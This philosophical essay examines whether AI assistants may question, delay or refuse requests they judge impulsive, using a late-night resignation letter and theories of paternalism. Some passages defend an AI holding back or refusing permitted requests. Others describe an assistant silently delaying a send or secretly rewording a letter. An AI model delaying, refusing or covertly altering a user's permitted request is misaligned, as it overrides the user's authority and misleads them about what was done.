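# Soft paternalism in AI assistants that question or delay requests they judge impulsive

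## What it means for an assistant to hold back a hasty request

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. Most arguments about it concern laws (seatbelts, drugs, compulsory pensions) or doctors who keep things from their patients. AI assistants now raise the same question because they act on text as well as draft it. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, work across a user's apps and look for ways to help before anyone asks. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they have been available to subscribers on ordinary paid plans worldwide since December 2, 2026. An agent with that kind of access can either carry out a request its user will regret or hold it back.

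Suppose a user quarrels with their manager and hours later, at 1 a.m., tells an assistant with access to their email to send a resignation letter now. The letter is clear, breaks no law and endangers nobody. The only reason to hesitate is that the request may be impulsive, meaning the user made it in a passing state of mind or without reflection and might not stand by it later.

In *Mr A Evans v LH Quarry Plant Limited*, a 2018 English employment tribunal case, a sales director under investigation for misconduct emailed his resignation at 20:21 on a Friday. At 12:18 on the Monday he asked to withdraw it, calling it a knee-jerk reaction under stress. The managing director refused, and the tribunal dismissed the sales director's claims for unfair and wrongful dismissal. A clear resignation normally binds the person who gives it. The judge also found that this one was not impulsive. The sales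 director had known of the allegations for ten days, had read up on gross misconduct, and had asked through a colleague whether the firm would let him resign. An assistant that judged by the hour and a bad phone call earlier that day could easily have mistaken his resignation for an impulsive one.

### Six responses

The assistant in the example has roughly six options, running from the least intrusive to the most.

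1. Comply. The letter goes at once. The user bears whatever it brings, and the assistant adds no cost of its own.
2. Comply and voice concern. The letter goes, with a remark that the employer may hold the user to it. This costs a few seconds and perhaps some irritation.
3. Ask a question. The assistant writes back before sending. *Who's in Charge?* offers examples of questions that return a decision to the user, such as "What matters most to you here?" The user loses a minute and has to explain themselves to a machine, at 1 a.m., in a temper.
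4. Require confirmation. The letter stays a draft until the user presses a button. The user owes nobody a reason, but has to go through a set step before anything happens.
5. Delay. The assistant keeps the letter until, say, eight in the morning. The user loses seven hours, and sometimes the whole point of sending, if they wanted to be out before a disciplinary meeting.
6. Refuse. The assistant will not send the letter at all, and the user has to find another way.

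The ordering is rough, especially at both ends. "Comply and voice concern" is one example. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning models with a written specification, includes the principle that a model should make the risks clear and then respect the user's choice, since doing otherwise "usurps" it. This works in a chat window, where the user does the sending. But an agent that prints a warning and sends the letter in the same second has warned the user too late. For the warning to be useful, the agent has to wait for an answer, however briefly, which means it is asking a question.

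If an assistant openly refuses to send a letter at 1:00, the user can still send it from their own mailbox at 1:01. If the assistant silently delays the letter instead, the user goes to sleep believing it has gone and has no chance to get round the delay. The silent delay is surely worse for this reason, even though the letter does eventually go out.

This is also why delay differs from unwelcome advice. A friend who says "don't post it" is giving an opinion, but one who takes the letter to post and keeps it until morning has decided when it will arrive. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), which examines whether users keep authority over what an assistant carries out, makes the general point that having the final choice over AI-written text does not by itself give a person control over the action the text performs. The user in the example may have approved every word of the letter and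 still not control whether the assistant sends it.

An announced delay is fairly mild for a user who can get around the assistant in a minute with their phone. For someone who has handed over most of their correspondence to the assistant, or who has a disability and does all their writing through it, getting around it is much harder, and a delay comes close to blocking the request.

### Which of these are paternalistic?

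The usual test comes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* he proposes three conditions for a paternalistic act or omission:

1. It interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The person interfering does not have the other's consent.
3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will make the other person better off, or otherwise serve their interests, values or good.

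Because the definition includes omissions, it covers an assistant that leaves a letter in the drafts folder, even though the assistant has, in one sense, done nothing.

Neither complying with a request nor voicing concern about it meets the first condition, because neither interferes with the user. In the 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin excluded laws that only require sellers to disclose facts, because a borrower who learns the true interest rate loses no meaningful liberty. The same is true of a user whose assistant mentions that a resignation is hard to take back.

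Engelen (2018), in *Paternalism Revisited*, reviews two books, one by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and one by Julian Le Grand and Bill New, that drop that test's conditions about interference and consent. They instead define an act as paternalistic if it reflects distrust of the other person's ability to choose well. By that standard, even a gentle remark is paternalistic if the assistant makes it on the assumption that the user is thinking badly. Irritated users probably mean this when they call a chatbot paternalistic. Dworkin answers that without interference, the word "benevolence" would do just as well as "paternalism". His view seems stronger for an agent with access to someone's email account, since the dispute there is over who controls the sending.

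Questions and confirmations are harder to classify. Dworkin counts imposing requirements or conditions among the clear cases of interference, and an assistant that holds a letter until the user answers a question is imposing a condition, though a slight one. How to classify it depends largely on why the condition is there. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, written for an agent the company released in 2025, sorted tasks by how much harm they could do and how easily it could be reversed. It called for explicit confirmation before risky steps, such as making payments and sending emails, and gave buying the wrong pair of shoes as an example of what might go wrong. Such a check guards against the agent's mistakes in carrying out the user's instruction, so it is hard to see as interference with the user. But a confirmation box that may look identical on the screen protects the user from their own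 instruction if it appears because it is 1 a.m. and the user sounds furious.

Delay and refusal meet all three conditions when the assistant imposes them for the user's good and the user has not agreed. There are two ways to resist that conclusion. One goes through the motive. A developer may hold back angry letters to avoid blame, or because the letter insults a colleague, and then the user's good is not the only reason. (Dworkin himself asks whether "only" is too strict. And a hold that exists to spare the company embarrassment is hardly more respectful for failing to be paternalism.)

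The other, more interesting way is to ask whether holding back a request interferes with the user's liberty. Dworkin describes a father who distrusts one child's handling of money and leaves it to another child to spend on the first one's behalf. The father does not seem to interfere with anyone's liberty, because the first child had no legal claim to the inheritance. Perhaps an assistant that declines to send a letter is like the father, withholding a favour it never owed. The comparison suits a delegate badly, though it would suit a helper acting in its own right. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give the agents goals and define what the agents can do on their own. A user who has been told this, and has handed over an account because of it, has a decent claim to have the letter sent.

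A pause the user agreed to in advance may be just as annoying at 1 a.m. as one the assistant imposes unprompted, but it is not paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, at least as long as the agreement still stands. Google's *Gmail Labs* (2008) offered an opt-in feature called Mail Goggles, which made people solve a few simple sums after they clicked "send" on a late-night Friday email. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*, from December 2026, recommends a rule that lets the agent draft emails but never send one until the user has approved the exact wording and recipients.

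### Soft and hard, weak and strong

Most of the argument over whether a paternalistic delay is wrong depends on the distinction between soft and hard paternalism, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg put in its standard form. Soft paternalism is the view that interference is justified only to find out whether a choice is voluntary and informed, or to stop one that is not. Hard paternalism is the view that it is sometimes right to override even a voluntary and informed choice for the chooser's own good. In the usual example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and may not know about the damage. A soft paternalist will grab him, make sure he knows, and let go if he still wants to cross, while a hard paternalist may keep holding him back.

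In the resignation case, a soft paternalist assistant holds the letter while it checks whether the user understands that the job may be gone for good and still wants to resign. If so, it sends the letter at 1:05, even if resigning looks foolish. A hard paternalist assistant may still hold the letter because the user has a mortgage and no other offer. The two assistants look the same until the user answers.

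Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes the soft view as allowing interference only where the person did not choose the action "in a substantially voluntary way". The word "substantially" is open to interpretation, and Feinberg requires a choice to be more voluntary the riskier and less reversible it is. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg was asking when harm to oneself is a good reason for a criminal prohibition. An assistant that holds back an email interferes much less and has no power to prosecute, so his answer applies to it only by analogy.

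Weak and strong paternalism differ in what the interference may correct. A weak paternalist will interfere with the means a person has chosen if those means are likely to defeat the person's own ends. A strong paternalist will interfere with the ends as well. Suppose a user writes an angry resignation letter at 1 a.m. and asks an assistant to send it. If the user wants to leave on good terms, with a reference and this year's bonus, the letter is a poor way to do so, and a weak paternalist may hold it. If the user knows this but cares more about never spending another morning in that office, only a strong paternalist would hold the letter.

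The line between means and ends depends on how specifically one describes the end, as Sunstein (2013) concedes in *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism*. If the user's end is "to send this letter now", every pause interferes with it, but if the end is "for life to go well", even a flat refusal counts as help with the means. Sunstein finds this difficulty worst when a person later regrets a choice, as with the resignation. He suggests asking about the person's welfare over time instead, but that is hard to judge for an assistant that knows its user mainly through an inbox.

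Engelen prefers to keep describing such cases in terms of goals. Someone who stays in bed and misses a job interview is pursuing a second goal, staying in bed, rather than choosing a bad means to employment. They would like to overcome that second goal. On that reading, the user at 1 a.m. wants both to hit back at the manager and to have a career, and what matters is which desire they identify with.

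### Two meanings of "soft"

The word "soft" also has a second, looser meaning that is easily confused with the first. According to Engelen, most philosophers use the word for interference with people whose choices are not voluntary, while most economists use it for interference that imposes little cost on the chooser. Sunstein uses it as the economists do. He places interference on a continuum from soft to hard according to how large a cost, psychological or material, it imposes on the chooser, whereas Feinberg's distinction depends on the chooser's state. *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) discusses several other ways to draw the line.

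A pause can be soft in one of these senses and hard in the other. An assistant might learn that a user has planned for months to resign and just happens to be doing it after a quarrel, then ask "Are you sure?" once more in the hope of putting them off. The question takes two seconds to dismiss, so by the economists' measure it is about as soft as interference gets. Feinberg's view doesn't support it, though, because the assistant already knew the choice was voluntary and informed. If the user is instead too drunk to understand what the resignation letter commits them to, Feinberg's view can allow the assistant to lock all outgoing mail until morning with no override, even though this is well towards the hard end of the economists' measure.

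Libertarian paternalism steers people towards what they would themselves judge better while leaving every option open and easy to take. Its typical tool is the nudge, a change in how options are presented. Because this kind of influence already has a name, "soft paternalism" can keep Feinberg's meaning.

There are four positions on what the assistant should do with the letter. The first is that it should send the letter, after at most stating the risks, because the decision belongs to the user. The second, soft paternalism, is that it should pause just long enough to learn whether the user means it and knows what it involves. The third, gentle friction, is that it may slow the user down wherever that is likely to help, as long as sending stays easy. The fourth is that it may pause only if the user arranged for a pause beforehand.

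## The case for doing what the user asked

People who think the assistant should send the resignation letter argue that a competent adult gets to decide whether to keep their own job, and that once they have decided, the assistant's opinion of the decision has no bearing on whether the letter should be sent. They can hold this view without thinking that resigning is wise.

### Mill on who knows best

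The classic defence of this view is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use compulsion to protect others, but never solely for the good of the person compelled. Dworkin's 1972 essay breaks the argument into steps. Restraint is an evil, so anyone who proposes it has to justify it. Where conduct affects only the person doing it, protecting others cannot justify restraint, which leaves the person's own good. Mill thinks compulsion will either fail to promote that good or do more harm than good.

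Mill supports that last step by claiming that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can, and cares more about how their life goes. An outsider has to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the particular case. The assistant hesitates at 1 a.m. because it presumes that people who resign late at night after a quarrel often regret it. The user knows how many quarrels came before this one and how much they have in savings. The sales director's Friday-night resignation also looked impulsive only to outsiders.

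Critics have long disputed Mill's claim that people are the best judges of their own interests. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart complained that Mill gives everyone the psychology of "a middle-aged man whose desires are relatively fixed", which poorly describes someone typing in a rage. Mill also allowed exceptions. Writing about government intervention, he conceded that people are not the best judges when they make an irrevocable decision now about what will suit them in the distant future, because they have not yet had the relevant experience. This may support pausing before sending a resignation, which is hard to reverse, but a user who has worked under the same manager for three years has plenty of experience to go on. The exception fits better when a user asks the assistant to sign a ten-year lease in a city they have never visited.

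Dworkin points out that the argument that people know their own interests best creates only a presumption in favour of letting them choose. If assistants became better than people at predicting what those people would regret, the same argument would start to support delaying their requests. Dworkin thinks Mill was so absolute because he also argued that being able to choose is good whether or not the choice is wise. On this view, a person's way of laying out their life is best "because it is his own mode". Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, quotes Richard Arneson's remark that a person's settled values may include a taste for impetuous decisions and a dislike of careful thought. An assistant that tells such a user to sleep on it is asking them to live by somebody else's values.

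Mill also argues in *On Liberty* that people develop judgement and self-control only by using them, as they do muscles. A user who knows that the assistant will catch every rash email has less reason to stop and think before asking for one. Unlike the argument about knowledge, this one gets stronger as assistants get better, because a more reliable assistant leaves its user with less practice. The obvious reply is that a rash email can lose someone their job, which is too much to risk for the sake of practice.

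### A means to their own good

Kantian ethics requires treating people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. That usually means not using someone for one's own purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kantians also apply the principle to paternalism, holding that denying adults the right to make their own decisions, however mistaken, treats them simply as means to their own good.

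Paternalism can wrong a user even when it benefits them, because the paternalist takes over setting the user's goals. If a user asks for a resignation letter at 1 a.m., their goal is to leave that job. An assistant that holds back the letter to protect the user's career is managing the user for the sake of the career, roughly as a firm manages a difficult employee.

If part of a person's good is being respected as an independent agent, then overriding a user's decision is a loss to them, even if the pause saves their salary and they are grateful the next morning. The saved salary alone therefore doesn't show that the pause made them better off.

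Kantians already forbid lying and force, the main tools of paternalism, so they can easily explain why a silent delay is wrong. An assistant that holds back the letter lies if it replies "Sent", and it still deceives the user if it says nothing and lets them go to bed thinking the letter was sent. An announced ten-second hold, with a button to skip it, involves no lie and hardly any force. Anyone who also objects to that hold needs to explain what is wrong with paternalism besides deceit and restriction.

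### Why ten seconds can be too long

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin offered one in a paper of 2000 on unfair contracts. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, quotes the definition in full. In plainer words, A treats B paternalistically when:

1. A aims to affect B or B's sphere of legitimate agency;
2. A substitutes A's own judgement or agency for B's;
3. the matter concerns B's interests, or something else that is legitimately B's to control;
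4. A does this because A thinks their own judgement or agency is, or is likely to be, better than B's in some respect.

Begon describes Shiffrin's example of someone who refuses to help a friend build shelves because they think the friend should learn carpentry and will not do so without a push. Shiffrin counts the refusal as paternalistic even though it coerces nobody. On that view, an assistant cannot escape the charge by claiming that it merely withheld a favour. Agreeing with the user about what is good for them does not help either. Hiding the cigarettes of a friend who wants to quit is still paternalistic, because the person hiding them trusts the friend's judgement but not their will.

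Shiffrin goes further than most and doesn't require that a paternalist be trying to benefit the other person at all. One of Shiffrin's cases is a conference participant who interrupts someone's question to phrase it better. According to Begon, few philosophers share the intuition that this is paternalism, but assistants could easily do something similar. An assistant that tones down a resignation letter before sending it, without telling the user, because it can put the point more elegantly, has taken over something that was the user's to control.

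Jonathan Quong's related definition, from 2011, keeps the aim of benefiting B. A acts paternalistically when A tries to improve B's welfare in a decision B faces, and does so because of a negative judgement about B's ability to handle that decision, assuming B has the relevant information. The abilities in question are practical reasoning, willpower and managing emotions. The wrong is an insult to B's standing, because A treats an adult as if they lacked, at least for the moment, the capacity to pursue their own good rationally, while assuming that A has it. An assistant that holds the letter because the user sounds furious fits this definition almost exactly, but one that mentions a bonus due on Friday need not, since a capable person may not know the date.

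Shiffrin defines paternalism by whose judgement governs and Quong by what A thinks of B, and neither test depends on whether a pause lasts ten seconds or seven hours. Feinberg was similarly strict, writing that there is "no such thing as a 'trivial interference' with personal sovereignty".

Cornell describes cases in which the smaller interference is the worse one. A husband whose wife overworks cancels her Friday meetings without asking, turns up at her office and makes her go sailing. Another husband uses no force, but he hides his wife's BlackBerry where she will forget it and is slow to pass on messages from work. Cornell finds the second husband more objectionable, though his wife can more easily carry on as she likes. In a parallel case, a friend makes a smoker ask permission before each cigarette and always grants it. A confirmation box that appears whenever the user sounds upset,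 and always lets the request through, is much like that friend's rule.

Shiffrin and Quong both make the wrong of paternalism depend on the paternalist's motive, which is awkward when the paternalist is software. Cornell locates the wrong in what the act expresses, so people can be paternalistic by accident, just as they can insult someone by accident. This view is easier to apply to an assistant because it doesn't require deciding whether a language model distrusts anyone, only what a reasonable user would take the pause to imply. A confirmation box triggered by a user's tone implies something about that user, unlike one that everyone sees before every email.

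Peter de Marneffe replies to accounts of paternalism as an insult that everyone makes errors of practical judgement, so supposing that someone is making one now implies only that they are imperfectly rational, like everybody else. Cornell agrees, and finds it a little arrogant to object to every instance. The problem starts when the implied superiority becomes wholesale. Their view seems right about a single pause. Begon observes that even anti-paternalist philosophers argue only that paternalism is presumptively wrong. If so, a ten-second pause is a small wrong that a good reason could outweigh, and the wrong grows with repetition.

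Two philosophers whom Begon discusses leave less room for weighing. David Enoch holds that it is not wrong to believe, on good evidence, that someone is about to make a mistake, but it is wrong to act on that belief. Daniel Groll holds that a competent person's will should silence other considerations about their good, not just outweigh them. If the assistant sends the letter because the user's wish slightly outweighs the regret it forecasts, then on Groll's view it has still treated the user paternalistically, since it treated their decision as one input among several.

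This is the strongest sense in which a request can settle the matter, but it applies only to someone whose will is "intact". Mill had already made an exception for a man who does not know that the bridge he is about to cross is damaged, and a person in a rage at 1 a.m. may or may not be another exception.

### When asking is already paternalistic

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of their agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on their sphere of agency. Shiffrin, by contrast, thought that reasoning with a person avoids paternalism because it shows respect for their agency. Cornell suggests that anyone who doubts Tsai's claim go to the nearest McDonald's and politely tell everyone in the queue the nutritional content of their meals.

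Whether the assistant's "Are you sure?" reflects distrust of the user depends on what prompted it. The question expresses doubt about the user's competence if the assistant asks because of the late hour and the swearing, but not if it asks because there are two draft letters in the folder and it cannot tell which one to send.

An assistant that asks "Are you sure?" gives the user no reason to reconsider, so the question conveys little except doubt about them. "Your contract requires three months' notice and this letter gives none. Send it anyway?" identifies a specific problem for the user to consider. It might still irritate them, but an assistant could ask it while trusting them to handle the answer.

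Tsai's worry about intrusion, as Begon explains it, is that giving people reasons can pre-empt their own deliberation. An unrequested list of pros and cons does part of the thinking for a user who is still deciding whether to resign. Once the user has said "send it", they have finished thinking, or believe they have, and the question reopens the decision. The assistant's question also holds up the letter until the user answers, which a bystander's would not. A bare "Are you sure?" prompted by the user's temper therefore meets all three conditions. The question about notice may not meet the first two, in which case the charge does not apply.

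Tsai's critics dispute what goes wrong in such cases. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts that persuasion can be disrespectful, but attributes the wrong to its going against the person's will. This view would be easier for an assistant to apply. Once a user has said "stop asking me that", asking again is wrong, while a user who likes the question has no complaint. Bondy (2024) argues that if persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is because it interferes with someone's inquiry in order to improve their beliefs. That account fits a user who is still thinking the matter over better than one who has stopped.

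An assistant can also disrespect a user by keeping quiet. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, works from the premise that trying to persuade people is an essential way of recognising their rational agency. Galley is writing about moral disagreements, but the premise applies to assistants too. An assistant that sends the letter without comment because it has decided the user is too angry to reason with hardly shows them more respect than one that asks first.

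### What a friend may ask

Friends often ask each other "are you sure?", and mostly no one takes offence. Why should the same question be an insult when an assistant asks it?

Tsai's account of friendship in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* counts against an assistant that questions its user's requests. Friends have a shared history and joint projects, and they have made themselves vulnerable to each other, so they may call late at night or ask personal questions that would be creepy from an acquaintance. When a friend doubts that we can look after ourselves in some matter, the doubt usually doesn't insult us, because it rests on weaknesses we chose to show them. Users typically show an assistant their mailbox to get their mail dealt with, not to share their weaknesses.

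An assistant with ten years of someone's email may know things about them that their friends do not, but this knowledge does not put it in the same position as a friend. Tsai considers and rejects the idea that friends differ from others only in having better information.

Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, gives a different account of standing, on which wrongful paternalism is treating someone as though you were their parent when you are not. Parents have latitude because of a committed, forward-looking relationship of influence, in which people help to make each other who they are. Such relationships come in degrees, so a grandparent or a swimming coach can have one to some extent. A user who has talked to the same assistant every day for two years is probably open to its influence too, but the commitment is harder to find because the developer can replace the model next month.

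Friends are also accountable for their advice. If a friend talks someone out of resigning and the job stays miserable, the friend will hear about it for years. They can apologise, and their advice will count for less next time. Tsai notes that helping someone can subtly make them less of an equal, a risk that is smaller between friends because each depends on the other. Users never get to talk the assistant out of a decision of its own. Cornell thinks an intervention stings much less when the person intervening shares the failing. A friend who once quit in a temper and spent the spring looking for work can mention it, but an assistant has no such experience to draw on.

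The comparison does hold for plain facts. An assistant may tell a user that the letter is about to go to the whole department, just as a stranger may tell someone that their bag is open. The assistant needs only the information and a reason to think the user lacks it, not any special standing.

When an assistant does question or delay a request, an institution may be a better model than a friend. Tsai observes that people mostly resent paternalistic laws for limiting what they can do, and seldom take them as personal slights, because the laws are not aimed at anyone in particular. An official who announces that Americans should save more is easier to bear than an in-law who tells you that you should. A standard confirmation before any email that is hard to take back is like the official's announcement, while a warmly worded question prompted by the user's tone is more like the in-law's advice.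 Developers' rules against preachiness can make such a question sound gentler, but they don't give the assistant a close relationship with the user.

Anyone who thinks the user's request settles the matter still has to allow for timely warnings. The best solution is probably for the assistant to give them before the user asks it to act. If it helped draft the letter, it could have mentioned the notice period then, and it would have had nothing left to raise when the user said "send it".

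## The case for pausing to check that the choice is voluntary

An assistant can warn a user early only if the user involves it early. If a user pastes in a finished letter at 1 a.m. and writes "send this now", the assistant has had no earlier chance to warn them, so it must either ask now or send the letter without asking. Soft paternalists would let it ask, and hold the letter only until it is clear that the user means to send it.

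### The damaged bridge

The standard example of soft paternalism comes from Mill's *On Liberty*. A traveller is about to cross a damaged bridge, and there is no time to warn them. Mill says that an officer, or anyone else, may seize the traveller without really infringing their liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and the traveller "does not desire to fall into the river".

Mill's bridge example justifies less interference than it seems to. His bystander is sure of the danger and has no time to warn the traveller. Where there is only a risk of harm, Mill says, nobody but the traveller can judge whether it is worth running, so a bystander should only warn them. A resignation only risks harm, and an assistant almost always has time to show a warning. Under the bridge example alone, the assistant could warn the user and wait for an answer, but would then have to send the resignation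 letter.

Mill's traveller also lacks a fact, and would probably turn round if told that the planks were rotten. The user at 1 a.m. may already know everything relevant, since they wrote the letter and know who will read it and that the job will be gone. If the assistant may still hold the letter, it must be because of the user's state of mind. Mill's rule that bystanders should only warn does not cover children, the delirious, or people in a "state of excitement or absorption" that keeps them from using their judgement fully. He did not explain how excited a person has to be for this exception to apply.

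### What makes a choice voluntary

In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, a chapter that reprints his 1971 essay "Legal Paternalism", Feinberg argues that a state that may always protect people from themselves will treat adults as children. But if nobody may ever do so, it is hard to explain why a passer-by may stop a stranger from cutting off his own hand. His solution is to ask whether the choice is really the person's own. People take a risk fully voluntarily when they know all the relevant facts and are under no pressure or compulsion. Misinformation, excitement, impetuousness, drink and immature reasoning all make a choice less voluntary. A barely voluntary choice is as alien to the person as somebody else's.

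Feinberg illustrates this with a Mr Roe, whose doctor refuses him a drug because it will harm him. In the first version, Roe insists that it won't. He is wrong about a medical fact, so he isn't choosing what he thinks he is, and the doctor may refuse. In the second, Roe replies that he wants to be harmed. This is so odd that one may presume something is wrong with him, but if he can convince an impartial panel that nothing is, he gets the drug. In the third, Roe knows the drug is likely to harm him and thinks the pleasure is worth it. Feinberg finds this case the most troublesome. If the drug is about as dangerous as nicotine, he would have the state keep reminding Roe of the risks, and perhaps tax the drug, but not forbid it. A user who says "I know what this will cost me, and I'm done with that place" is much like Roe in the third version.

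Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, expands the account into a model of a perfectly voluntary choice. It has five parts:

- The chooser is competent.
- Nobody coerces them, and they are not choosing under duress.
- Nobody manipulates them by subtler means, such as hypnotic suggestion.
- They are not choosing out of ignorance or a mistaken belief about the circumstances or the likely consequences.
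- Nothing is temporarily distorting the choice, such as impulse, fatigue, agitation, rage, a gripping mood, alcohol, pain or severe time pressure.

The user in the example meets the first four conditions and fails the fifth in several ways. But Feinberg expects nearly everyone to fail at least one condition, and doubts that his readers can think of many choices of their own that met them all. He asks whether someone who stops doing favours for a person who wronged them acts less than voluntarily because they are angry, or whether a headache makes taking an aspirin less voluntary. Some decisions also have to be made quickly, such as those of boxing judges, who have a minute. The model does not settle whether anger and haste make a wish less a person's own, which is a hard question in itself.

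Feinberg also concedes that his 1971 standard for voluntary choice was too strict. He had borrowed Aristotle's notion of deliberate choice, which requires time, information and a clear head. Few choices meet that standard, so a soft paternalist who used it could interfere almost as often as a hard one. In the later book, the soft paternalist must leave some dangerous choices alone even though the person made them in a hurry, while excited, or without deliberating. An assistant that delays every request from an upset user is applying the 1971 standard.

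### A standard that moves with the stakes

Feinberg asks whether a choice is "voluntary enough", and the answer depends on what the person stands to lose. If B is about to put cherry jam on his toast in the belief that it is strawberry, A may mention it but may not grab the spoon. If B is pouring arsenic on his eggs, A must step in and find out whether B knows what he is doing. Similarly, A may warn a drunk who is about to jump into a shallow, icy pond, but should question him carefully before letting him jump into a river deep enough to drown in.

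The standard for treating a choice as voluntary rises with the gravity and likelihood of the harm. It also rises when the harm would be irreversible, because nobody could correct a mistaken judgement that the person meant it. Below a certain level of danger, the soft paternalist has no interest in how people choose, even if they often choose thoughtlessly.

An onlooker's opinion that the goal is not worth the risk must never raise the standard of voluntariness that a choice has to meet. If it did, Feinberg says, the onlooker's values would influence what is supposed to be a judgement about voluntariness. If a safer route leads to the same goal and the person doesn't know about it, their choice of the dangerous route is less voluntary than it looks, and someone should tell them. If they still prefer the dangerous route, even for reasons they can't explain, the soft paternalist "must let him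 proceed".

Some acts justify a check simply because people so rarely do them voluntarily. Feinberg thinks there are few of these. He excludes suicide because people's reasons for it vary too much to presume anything from the intention alone, and he would justify intervening there because the harm is grave and final. Resignation surely isn't one of them either, since people resign every day for good reasons. An assistant that checks a resignation should therefore do so because of the harm a mistake would cause, and it can ask the same question of every user who wants to send a resignation letter, calm or furious. This makes the question less insulting and spares the assistant from guessing the user's mood, which it may do badly.

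Feinberg also changed his mind about who has the burden of proof. In 1971 he first suggested that a man stopped by a policeman from cutting off his own hand should have to prove to a tribunal that he was calm and competent, then wondered whether this asked too much. By 1986 he thought that requiring such proof would be "a dubious compliment" to the man's autonomy. If that is right, an assistant has to find out quickly what it needs to know, without requiring users to prove that they are calm.

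### A takeaway, a bike and a resignation

Put together, these rules allow an assistant to pause a request for as long as it takes to find out whether the user means it and knows what it involves. The check should be in proportion to the stakes, and it ends when the user confirms. (Feinberg says that soft paternalism legitimises some private interferences as well as public ones.)

Suppose a user who is tired, hungry and angry asks the assistant to order a large pizza at 1 a.m. The choice is well short of fully voluntary, but the assistant should place the order anyway, because losing thirty dollars and sleeping badly is the worst likely result, and that harm is minor. If the user instead asks for chicken satay and once told the assistant about a peanut allergy, the assistant should check before ordering, even if the user is calm.

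Next the user asks for a $1,900 exercise bike that the shop will take back within thirty days. The sum is much larger, but the user can undo a mistake by repacking the bike and paying the return postage. One line stating the total and the return terms, with a button to confirm, seems about right. The return period gives the user most of the benefit of a delay, and the user has the bike in the meantime. The assistant could offer a reminder a few days before the period ends. It would have reason to check more carefully if the sale were final, or if the user had $2,000 in the bank and rent due on Friday, but not just because it expects the bike to go unused. If it knows that another shop sells the same bike for $1,400, it should mention that.

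The resignation letter is the most serious of the three. The user could lose their income and may be unable to withdraw the resignation, as the sales director found. So the assistant may hold the letter, if it says it is doing so, and ask about whatever is in doubt. If the user's contract pays the annual bonus only to staff still employed on the 31st, the assistant should mention that. If it knows of nothing so specific, it can ask something like "This ends your job, and they may not let you take it back. Send it now?" It may offer to send the letter in the morning instead. If the user answers "yes, send it", the assistant sends the letter.

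The problem with that last step is that a question can supply a missing fact without making the person any less angry, so they are still furious when they say "yes". An example from Feinberg seems to favour waiting. B, drunk and badly informed, agrees to a dangerous proposal. Others may block the deal until the next morning, and must let it go ahead only if B, now sober and informed, agrees again.

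The example fits some 1 a.m. users better than others. A very drunk user may not take in the question, so their answer is poor evidence that the choice is voluntary. An angry user who replies "I know about the bonus, I don't care, send it" has clearly read and answered the question. Their choice seems voluntary enough, because Feinberg lets some dangerous choices stand even though people made them in a state of excitement, and losing a job is bad but seldom permanent ruin. A soft paternalist could reasonably want stronger evidence from the same user before the assistant deletes the only copy of their family photographs.

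### Whether such a pause is paternalism at all

The philosopher Tom Beauchamp argued that soft paternalism is hardly paternalism. In a passage that Feinberg quotes, he reasons that someone who endangers himself unknowingly or unwillingly is not acting on his own purposes. Rescuing him is therefore much like protecting him from another person, because the danger comes from outside his will. Beauchamp concluded that the ordinary principle against harming others already covers such cases.

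Feinberg agrees with most of this. He would have preferred to call his own view "soft anti-paternalism", and keeps the usual name only to avoid confusion. But he rejects Beauchamp's conclusion. When a drunk is about to jump into a river, the rescuer has to physically restrain the drunk, because there is no second person to restrain.

Beauchamp's argument also doesn't explain why one may delay a voluntary choice to check whether it is voluntary, which soft paternalism permits. It only explains why one may stop an involuntary choice. An assistant that checks will ask the same question of a user who has planned to resign since March and one who would change their mind by morning. For the first user, the pause delays a voluntary choice, so it is paternalism by Dworkin's definition. However carefully the assistant checks, it will always delay some users whose choices are voluntary.

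The pause therefore needs another defence, and one candidate is an argument from agreement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. People who know they are prone to depression might all agree in advance to short interventions that establish whether they are depressed when they try to harm themselves. Similarly, people who know they have a temper would probably accept a ten-second question before sending an email that would get them fired. They would be much less likely to accept a question before every email, or a wait until morning. This is only a guess about what users would agree to, and asking them would give stronger evidence.

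### Whether the moving standard lets hard paternalism in

If the standard for voluntariness can rise without limit as the danger grows, any sufficiently dangerous choice will fail to meet it. A soft paternalist could then block exactly what a hard paternalist would block, while claiming only to check that the choice is voluntary. Pope (2002) makes a broader charge of this kind in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, arguing that Feinberg stretched the definition of soft paternalism to justify restrictions that are really hard paternalism. Pope objects to calling these restrictions soft, but defends hard paternalism itself under seven conditions.

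Feinberg anticipates the objection. He replies that the soft paternalist aims to prevent harm that people have not truly chosen to suffer or to risk, and that great danger only makes it more important to establish whether they have. He can also point out that people are able to meet his standard. His most demanding example is someone who wants to start taking heroin. Knowing the risks in the abstract isn't enough, and they may need to meet advanced addicts and see how they live. But if they do all that and still want the drug, Feinberg accepts that the choice is voluntary. This suggests a test for assistants. The hold may really be a check if the user could say something tonight that would get the letter sent, but otherwise it is a refusal.

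Part of the trouble is that Feinberg doesn't separate how voluntary a choice has to be from how sure others have to be that it is voluntary. He argues that nobody can correct a mistaken judgement after irreversible harm, but this supports only requiring greater certainty. A bank asks for extra identification before a large transfer because it wants to be surer that the customer is genuine. An assistant that checks a resignation more carefully than a pizza order for the same sort of reason is not disguising hard paternalism. The heroin example adds the requirement that the person feel the danger as well as know about it, and there Pope's charge has more force. If an assistant made users contemplate a year of unemployment before it sent their resignation letter, it would be hard to argue that it was merely checking that the choice was voluntary.

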